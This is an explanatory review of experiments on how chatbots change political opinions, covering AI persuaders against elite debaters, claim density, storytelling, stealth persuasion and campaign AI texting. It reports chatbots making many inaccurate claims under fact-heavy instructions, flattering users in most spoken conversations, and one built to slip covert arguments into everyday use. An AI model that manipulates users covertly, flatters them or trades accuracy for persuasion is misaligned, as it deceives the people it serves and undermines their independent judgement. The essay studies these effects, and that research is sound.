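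| A prior search for meaning | The person already wants an answer | One convert went to Religious Science services in the morning and fundamentalist ones in the evening |

We can't tell from observation how much each mechanism contributes, because they usually occur together. In the same week, someone who moves into a communal house sees more of their new friends and less of their old ones, gets approval for agreeing, and takes a large step toward joining. It's also hard to say how much of the isolation the recruiters caused, because some early converts had few close friends to begin with. Lofland and Stark thought that most of these early converts could drop out of conventional society unnoticed.

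Unlike the other factors, a prior search for meaning is something recruits bring with them. It may help explain why a weekend that left most guests unmoved changed a few people's lives. It doesn't mean that those few were unusually weak. Barker found little support for that idea in psychological tests comparing converts with the general population, although some clinical psychologists disputed the tests.

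### Short chats and long attachments

If friendship comes before belief, a ten-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot should do little to change what matters most to someone. Missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, and the chatbot is a stranger too. A shift of a few points in opinion on a tax policy wouldn't refute this view, because people can change their minds about a tax without rearranging their lives. The view would be hard to defend if short chats regularly led people to take up a new faith or cut off their friends without first forming an attachment to anyone.

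Santoro and colleagues found that better-liked canvassers were no more persuasive, but those canvassers had made a favourable impression in only ten minutes. The friendships in the cult recruitment studies often went back years or grew through daily contact, so the finding may not count against the view that friendship comes before belief.

If friendship comes before belief, weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot should have more effect than a short exchange, and users should grow attached to the chatbot before they come to share its views. The effect should also be larger among people with few close friends, and smaller when someone the user loves objects to the conversations. If people usually agree first and become attached later, friendship is a result of persuasion and not its cause. Researchers could test this by studying users of companion chatbots, some of whom talk to them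 every day for months.

The harm should also fall mostly on a few people, which makes it easy to miss in an ordinary experiment. Suppose a chatbot moves four users in every hundred by 50 points on a 0 to 100 scale and has no effect on the other 96. The average effect is two points, the same as if everyone had moved by two, even though the 50-point shifts could damage four lives and a two-point shift might barely matter. A study with a few hundred participants would include only a handful of the people who shift this much, and they might drop out before the follow-up.

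If a chatbot with 100 million regular users had the same success rate as a missionary's cold call, one in 1,000, it would still convert 100,000 people. Human recruiters could never work on that scale, because each friendship takes up so much of their time. But they could invite a recruit to dinner, introduce a dozen friendly members and offer a room in the house, while someone recruiting through a chatbot alone could do none of this.

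## What persuades in a chatbot conversation: facts, stories or listening

In the largest experiments, chatbots changed political opinions most when they very quickly supplied a lot of facts, or things that sounded like facts. These results don't support the idea that a chatbot should tell stories, as deep canvassers do, or the idea that it should ask questions so that people persuade themselves. Recruiters may spend months on a convert, but most chatbot experiments last about ten minutes, so they can test what a persuader should say but not the effect of friendship.

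### Champion debaters against a chatbot

In October 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues began comparing AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. In the three experiments that measured opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were six models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

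The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals they could argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Their bonus for each conversation depended on how persuasive they were relative to the AI, and the top performer won £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, where a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public. They earned £140 an hour, had a week to prepare, and competed for the same top prize. The researchers also recruited 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

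The table gives effects in percentage points, compared with a neutral chat. The AI's own effect was about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

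The last row comes from the second experiment alone, while the others pool all three. The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment, which is the figure to compare with the 4.1 after coaching.

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

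The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the largest, a coached debater's, was four points below the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers measured these effects minutes after the chat, and most of the AI's effect had gone when they checked again five to ten months later.

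### Slowing the chatbot down

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore created a version of the AI that roughly matched the debaters' message length and response time.

The slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). The ordinary AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. Participants stayed for as many turns with the slowed version, so early departures don't explain the gap.

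This makes it unlikely that the chatbots won through some psychological technique that people haven't discovered. At human speed, they were about as good as a well-prepared debater. But the researchers changed length and speed together, and waiting a minute and a half for fifty words is tedious, which may also have made the chatbots less persuasive. Participants rated the slowed chat about 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood, and nearly 12 points lower for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned. The larger drop is some evidence that losing information reduced persuasion more than the tedium did.

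The rules of the experiment also slowed the humans down, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing. The researchers had to ban pasting to keep people from using a chatbot's answers, but a campaign volunteer with a file of ready-made replies might have come closer to matching the AI.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count as a claim, but "everyone deserves a home" wouldn't. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the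 researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

This could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The data can't separate these explanations.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions to 19 language models arguing about 707 political issues. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight sets of instructions. Instructions based on deep canvassing and on moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, worked less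 well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Across the sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about twelve and was no more persuasive. The debaters either chose better claims or did something else that the count doesn't capture.

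The 2025 study contains a similar puzzle. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had chatbots send that reply. With open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of those points. The reward model was probably also picking better arguments.

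The reward model raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Making models bigger had less effect. Using ten times as much computing power for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers treated as equal in size differed by 3.5. A campaign could therefore have a persuasive model without using the largest one. Conversations using the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to persuade best moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

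Facts also mattered when the subject was a candidate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), studied elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Storytelling, testimonials and attempts to stir up anger worked less well than evidence, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article from AEI, a Washington think tank. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half.

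Chatbots had larger effects elsewhere. They moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland, and American opinions on legalising psychedelics by 10 to 14, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports. Experiments with human campaigners also found voters harder to move on presidential candidates than on ballot measures. The 3.9 points are a change in ratings straight after a chat, so they don't contradict the finding that late campaign contact wins almost no votes.

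### Whether the claims have to be true

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

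Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. The instructions that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less truthful. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with fewer than ten claims and 78% accuracy under other instructions. One plausible reason is that a model asked for so many facts runs out of accurate ones.

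The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make information up, and this didn't make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so we don't know how persuasive a chatbot that lied systematically would be. Still, making a chatbot stick to the truth probably wouldn't make it much less persuasive, as long as it had enough true things to say.

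### Chatbots that tell stories

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues make the best case for stories in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk to a chatbot about either immigration or smartphones. The two conversations had the same structure, so the smartphone conversation matched the treatment more closely than the one-minute placebo chat that canvassers have used at the door. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still lower by 2.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

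These figures are close to the effect of 0.12 per conversation that canvassers had when they exchanged stories about immigration on the doorstep. So having no immigrant friends or life experiences to tell stories about doesn't seem to have made the chatbot much less persuasive.

Costello and colleagues then searched the transcripts for what predicted a change of mind. The strongest predictor was a sequence in which the chatbot asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the chatbot told them about a specific immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information didn't predict change.

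The other two tests, like the Miami experiment, concern transgender people. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk to American adults for about six exchanges. They instructed it to draw out each person's values, tell simulated personal stories, and tailor its case to the person's answers on a morality questionnaire. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and feelings towards transgender people warmed by about four or five points.

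Most of the gains had faded a week later. The effect on people's willingness to act had almost vanished, and the effect on warmth had fallen by about half. The estimated effect on attitudes hardly changed, at about 0.09 in the models that corrected for dropout, but fewer than half the participants came back, and the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero in this smaller sample.

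Crabtree and colleagues gave the control group no conversation, which makes the result harder to interpret. About 12% of those assigned to the chatbot dropped out before the first set of outcome questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were those the chatbot irritated, their absence could account for some of the gain. Under the worst assumptions about who left, the first-day effect could be zero for three of the four measures.

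Offer-Westort and colleagues tested a simpler chatbot, which detected what a person was talking about and sent a suitable prewritten message containing either information or somebody else's experience. The messages were based on scripts that canvassers had used on the doorstep. The adjusted estimates were positive, but after allowing for uneven dropout, the researchers also couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

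### Why the results conflict

The experiments in which facts worked better measured opinions about policies, while those in which stories worked better mostly measured feelings about a group. Perhaps opinions and feelings respond to different things. Many people have never thought hard about a particular tax or planning rule, so a few good reasons can settle the question for them, but someone who feels uneasy around immigrants may not lack reasons. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was larger when participants knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than when they knew more (5.4), as we'd expect if the AI was filling gaps in their knowledge.

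But stories also changed policy views in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, where their effect on support for immigration policies was at least as large as their effect on prejudice. The effect on policy support was much smaller than the typical effect of facts in the British studies, which would be about 0.4 standard deviations if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. This difference may be due more to the topic than to the use of stories, because most Americans already have an opinion on immigration.

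"Deep canvassing" also means different things in different studies. In the 2025 study, chatbots given the deep canvassing instruction were supposed to draw out and listen to the user's views before arguing, while storytelling was a separate instruction. The poor result for deep canvassing is therefore evidence mainly against listening, consistent with Santoro and colleagues' finding that good listening did not make a canvasser's story more persuasive. Even this interpretation is uncertain, because conversations lasted at most ten turns, and a chatbot that spends the first few listening has less room for arguments.

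The transcript evidence for stories is weaker than it looks, because participants weren't randomly assigned to hear one. For example, the chatbot's sequence of question, admission and story fits someone who has never met an immigrant better than someone who has managed a crew of them for ten years. The first person may also have a less firm opinion that would have shifted without the story.

Crabtree and colleagues found a correlation of this kind that could mislead. In their transcripts, people whose top moral values matched the chatbot's arguments ended up nearly five points warmer towards transgender people than people with no match, which suggests that moral reframing works. But when the 2025 study assigned moral reframing at random, it did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Both results may be right, since the topics differed, but the randomised one deserves more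 trust. The evidence on claim density is also partly correlational, because researchers randomised instructions and speed but never the number of claims.

Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments reported that in 71% of their conversations, they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on information. These conversations were about as persuasive as the rest. However, this comparison relies on what persuaders remembered doing, and they may have switched to stories when the facts weren't working.

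The canvassers in the experiment were fundraisers, used to talking aloud to strangers about charities, but they had to type arguments about policy, so the AI did not beat deep canvassers at their own job. Anyone who persuades through a warm manner or an expressive face would have lost most of that advantage. The result is good evidence about persuasion by text but much weaker evidence about persuasion in person at the door.

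In the doorstep experiments, when canvassers discussed immigration without the stories, their arguments had almost no effect. The amount of information could explain this. A canvasser can't make 37 factual claims in a five-minute visit, and even elite debaters made only about three while typing. Chatbots' arguments may work because chatbots supply far more of them than any canvasser could. If so, the doorstep experiments never tested the method that chatbots now use.

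### Does it help to talk, or to know the person?

If information is mainly what persuades people, a chatbot might need only one good message instead of a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, with GPT-4 and about 3,700 Americans in May 2024. Half the participants discussed immigration and half discussed how schools should handle controversial topics, and the AI always argued against their view. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn motivational interview.

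Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the single generic message, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points.

The motivational interviewing chatbot is the most direct test so far of whether a chatbot can get people to persuade themselves. It gave no new arguments and worked only with what people told it. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that this version would be the most persuasive, but it was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. That counts against the prediction that a chatbot that asks questions would persuade as well as one that argues. However, the people in the study hadn't asked for help with a decision, and some probably had no doubts to draw out. The study also compared the versions straight after the chat, whereas the theory predicts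 that the advantage of people's own reasons will grow over time.

In the British study from the same period, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while the American ones took a few minutes at most. If facts persuade, a conversation should be more persuasive than a message only when it delivers more facts, and a short chat might not. That would explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither study held the number of facts constant, so this is a guess.

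The two studies' results on personalisation agree. In the British one, it added 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the chatbots' training used people's age, politics, education and own explanation of their views. These experiments therefore give little support to the fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. But none of them tested a chatbot that had talked to someone every day for a year, which would have much more information about that person than a survey collects.

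### Speaking instead of typing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. Speech should make a chatbot more persuasive if warmth and tone matter, but less persuasive if the amount of information matters, because people read faster than a chatbot can speak. The AI in the 2026 experiments wrote nearly 300 words per reply, or about 1,800 words in a typical six-turn conversation. Spoken chats in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) contained about 1,300 words in ten minutes, counting both speakers.

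Frantzi and colleagues had 616 people in Britain rate on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o, while a control group recorded their own views. The chatbot had instructions to hold a position but none to persuade. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved 0.96 points in that direction. When it argued the opposite, they moved 0.38 points the other way. It used evidence in 98% of the more successful conversations and 88% of the less successful ones. This is consistent with facts being persuasive, though one side may have had better arguments available.

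The chatbot also flattered people in about nine conversations out of ten, agreeing with them or softening its disagreement until it barely challenged them. People enjoyed these conversations more and found the chatbot more persuasive, but they didn't change their opinions more. Because so few conversations were free of flattery, Frantzi and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits Santoro and colleagues' study of listening.

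The experiment had no text version, so it can't show what speaking adds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports persuasion in both text and audio, but the audio group had only 24 people, and they could read a transcript as they talked. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work on political messages that found video only slightly more persuasive than text.

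Larger studies have compared one voice with another. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people took phone calls from AI agents that had the same instructions but either a male or a female voice. Neither was more persuasive overall, but female voices did worse when they argued for positions at odds with stereotypes about women. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* describes five experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls for businesses and also found no voice that worked best everywhere. Plain statements worked better than questions in those calls, which adds to the evidence against asking questions, although sales calls are very different from counselling sessions.

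### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would test one chatbot on two kinds of topic, such as an unfamiliar tax policy and feelings about immigrants. On each topic, researchers would randomly assign people to a version that gives facts, one that tells true stories about real people, one that only asks questions, or a placebo chat. All four versions would write the same number of words at the same pace. Everyone would answer questions about both policy and prejudice right after the chat and again a month later.

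To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.1, about the size of a doorstep effect, that is 1,600 people per version, or 12,800 for four versions and two topics. More would have to start, to allow for people who don't return after a month. The 2025 study had about six times as many participants, so the cost is no obstacle.

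If facts worked best on both topics, deep canvassers would have to explain why their own arguments fail without stories. If stories worked best on prejudice and facts on policy, campaigns would choose their method by topic. If questions worked best after a month but not on the first day, that would make it plausible again that people persuade themselves.

Researchers could test claim density at the same time by giving some people thirty true claims and others five, with the shorter list filled out to the same length with reasons that can't be fact-checked. Another group should hear the same true stories from trained deep canvassers on a video call. If the canvassers beat the chatbot, the fundraisers probably lost because they had to type.

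## Whether people will give a persuasive chatbot their attention

The chatbots that beat champion debaters were talking to people whom researchers were paying to take part, an advantage campaigns rarely have. A voter at home can delete a text or close a window. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the experiments on American, Canadian and Polish voters, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard.

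One obvious way around the problem is to hide the arguments inside a chatbot that people already use for other things. Another is to contact voters directly and hope they reply. Both had a serious trial in 2026.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The most direct test of hidden arguments is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot built to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally (stealth persuasion). The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation openly devoted to changing their view.

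Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The third group makes this much more informative than an ordinary null result. Similar people in that group changed their minds about the same policy when a chatbot argued with them openly, so it's unlikely that nobody could be persuaded on this policy or that the chatbot argued badly. Their shift also matches the survey experiments fairly well. If a standard deviation is 25 points, the shift comes to nine points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain in 2025.

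The stealth effect, estimated at 0.034 standard deviations, may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two of them would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to distinguish the estimate from zero. The true effect could also be a few times larger than the estimate, which would still be far below the effect of the overt conversation.

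### Why hidden arguments did so little

One explanation is that the topic rarely came up. People ask chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan dinners, and someone could easily go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. Suppose one participant in ten discussed it properly and moved by the full 0.36, while the other nine never raised it. The average would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found.

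Another possibility is that the topic came up fairly often but the arguments didn't work in that setting. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't write 300 words of evidence in reply to a question about something else. In the British experiments, chatbots persuaded most when they made dozens of factual claims in one sitting, but an inconspicuous chatbot might manage only two or three before the user noticed the persuasion. The user also wants an answer to their own question and may skim the rest.

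A stealth chatbot would do much better in the weeks before an election, when many people have questions about the candidates, if the arguments failed because people seldom raised the topic, but not if they failed because hidden arguments are weak. Comparing participants who often discussed the policy with those who never did would offer some evidence about which explanation is right, but people who bring up economic policy with a chatbot probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

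The experiment covered one economic policy, so it provides little evidence about persuasion on candidates or on subjects people ask about every day, such as their health. The chatbot also waited for an opportunity to raise the policy. A chatbot could instead steer conversations towards the topic, though this might annoy people or reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot in the experiment always argued against what the person already thought. It might be easier to push undecided people in one direction or strengthen the views of people who already agree.

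Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an overt conversation. That seems right, but it depends on how many people would agree to one. An overt conversation that moves people by 21 points has the same average effect as the stealth chatbot if about 5% of users accept the invitation, or about 9% on the finer attitude measure. A persuader who can get more than a tenth of people to talk would therefore have a larger average effect by doing it openly.

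### What happens to a million campaign texts

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections tried to start such conversations by text message. Their chatbots work from material the campaign has approved, and can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that he was "personally pretty against AI". His campaign used it anyway because he wanted more voters to feel that someone had listened to them.

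A person usually writes and sends the campaign's first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, one of the companies selling the service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language.

Most voters whom a campaign contacts never talk to its chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The table shows what each set of rates would mean for a million voters who get one text each.

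| | Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Vector Political's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 17,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Longer conversations | 1,700 to 3,400 (an hour or more) | 5,000 to 20,000 (ten or more texts) |

Vector Political has an interest in quoting high numbers, but its totals are at least consistent with its rates. It reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 8,000 to 12,000 per million texts. An hour of texting might contain only a few exchanges, because people put their phones down between messages.

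The pooled studies of visits and calls suggest that late in a general election, a campaign gains about one vote for every 170 conversations. If all 17,000 replies led to conversations as good as a canvasser's, a million texts would gain about 100 votes. At the top of that estimate's confidence interval, they would gain about 280, and at the bottom they would lose some. Counting only the long conversations gives 10 to 20 votes. On a policy question where a conversation moves people as much as Kalla's overt one did, 17,000 full conversations would change about 3,600 answers, or 0.36 percentage points across everyone on the list. This estimate is generous because some of the replies presumably just tell the campaign to stop.

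So even on generous assumptions, texting has a smaller average effect on the people it targets than the stealth chatbot does, if the chatbot's one-point effect is real. But a campaign can buy a list of phone numbers, while stealth persuasion requires control of a chatbot that people already use.

Campaigns benefit from texting in ways that vote totals don't capture. If a voter writes back about hospital closures, the campaign learns what to say next, even if the chatbot persuades nobody.

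### No sign of a swing

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, Democrats beat theirs by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about conversations because it comes from advertisements made with AI. Nobody assigned the spending at random, so Republicans might have done even worse without it. Polls also miss for many reasons unrelated to late persuasion. The results make a very large effect hard to believe, but few people who had read the earlier campaign experiments would have expected one.

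His other example is more relevant to attention. In 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations that had used its models to produce text very cheaply but had almost no audience. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such an operation spreads, and many of the accounts had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering.

Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their views very strongly. That is doubtful, because participants usually sign up for a paid survey before they know which issue they'll discuss, and in the British experiments chatbots persuaded many people who had disagreed at first.

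### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues use their distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to put a price on attention. A campaign pays for everyone who receives its message, including those who don't change their minds:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of getting one person to receive the message}}{\text{share of recipients it persuades}}$$

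Suppose a campaign spends $6 to bring each person into a chat. If the chat persuades 12 of every 100 people, the campaign spends $600 to gain 12 supporters, or $50 each. Halving the cost of attracting people would lower that to $25, and so would doubling the share of people the chatbot persuades.

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to measure the share of people persuaded. In the first, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether unauthorised immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. The second experiment tested a newer model on three policies with 5,267 people, and the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

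The chats were short, with participants typing about 90 or 100 words, but they still required more effort from people than a half-minute advertisement that plays while they wait for something else. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation that combined the effects with real-world figures on exposure. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods.

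That makes the chatbot look inexpensive, but they also found that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily. A campaign with more money can reach millions of people by buying another week of television, but it can't find another million who want to discuss college fees with a chatbot. The first people to accept are likely to be the cheapest to attract, so the average cost should rise as the campaign tries to reach more of the electorate.

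Better models have since changed one part of the calculation, the share of users a chatbot persuades. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If chatbots now persuade 50% more of their users, the hypothetical campaign's cost falls from $50 to about $33 per supporter. But greater persuasiveness doesn't get more people to start a chat. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

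A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone whose answer to a policy question changed, and changing an answer costs much less than gaining a vote. At $6 a conversation and one vote per 170 conversations, the hypothetical campaign would pay about $1,000 for each vote it gained late in a general election. Advertisements also change answers more cheaply than votes, so this doesn't show that chatbots are a worse buy. But multiplying the $50 cost per persuaded voter by the margin in a swing state would greatly underestimate the cost of changing the result.

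### Disliking the caller and believing the message

People might avoid AI outreach because they object to a machine doing it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) had 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain judge a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue that mattered to them. The researchers randomised whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its stated aim was to inform or to persuade.

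In both countries, people thought AI outreach was less acceptable than human outreach, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it. People reacted in the same five ways to outreach that openly aimed to persuade, whether it came from a person or an AI.

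The consistent AI penalty did not extend to a sixth question, about people's willingness to take part. So people clearly disapproved of AI outreach, but it is less clear that they would refuse it. Their answers about an imagined contact may also differ from how they would respond to a real one. A low reply rate wouldn't show that people are refusing AI, because a human usually writes the first text and many recipients will ignore it without knowing that an AI would take over if they replied. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed", but AI is only part of her complaint, because she also can't tell who is behind any of the texts.

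That may change as more states require campaigns to disclose the AI. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to say in the first message that the sender is a virtual assistant. Comparing reply rates with and without this notice would be a simple test of how much the AI itself puts people off.

Once a conversation has begun, people who know they are talking to a machine seem no harder to persuade, and may be easier. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed in advance, so they see little point in trying to change it. Stanford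 Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people reading political messages were similarly more open to the opposing side when they thought an AI had written its case.

The first experiment by Chen and colleagues found no such advantage. Half the chatbots introduced themselves as human and half as AI, and the difference in their effects on immigration attitudes was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. The margin of error was under 0.07, compared with a total effect of 0.36, so the label could have changed the effect by at most about a fifth. Holding back from an argument may matter less on immigration, where people's opinions are older than their opinions on morning exercise. On either result, aversion to AI reduces the number of people who listen to a persuader more than it reduces the persuader's influence on those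 who stay.

### When voters start the conversation

A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, while the companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already have users. According to the Pew Research Center, about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

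In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to get information about that year's elections. Candidates' positions and fact-checking were among the most common uses (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters asked for help researching their whole ballot or asked directly whom to vote for.

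Eight per cent is a small minority, but it is over 20 million people. Out of a million adults, 80,000 would consult a chatbot about the election, almost five times as many as would answer a million texts at the rate Tadepalli cites. These people start without being persuaded to, and they are looking for information, which gives them less reason to resist in the way Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found people resist openly persuasive contact.

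A supplier can change its chatbot's default answer for everyone who asks by changing the chatbot's instructions, without having to send anyone a message. This is the best reply to the argument that limited attention will keep AI persuasion small. The supplier may not even need to intend any influence. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events, written in response to simple questions, shifted people's social and political opinions.

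The Yale result fits better with the idea that Kalla's stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade than with the idea that unannounced influence is always weak. A person who asks about an event wants to read the answer, and the answer is entirely about that event. Most of Kalla's participants may have spent most of the eight weeks asking about something else. This could explain why a summary that nobody designed to persuade had more effect than a chatbot built for the purpose.

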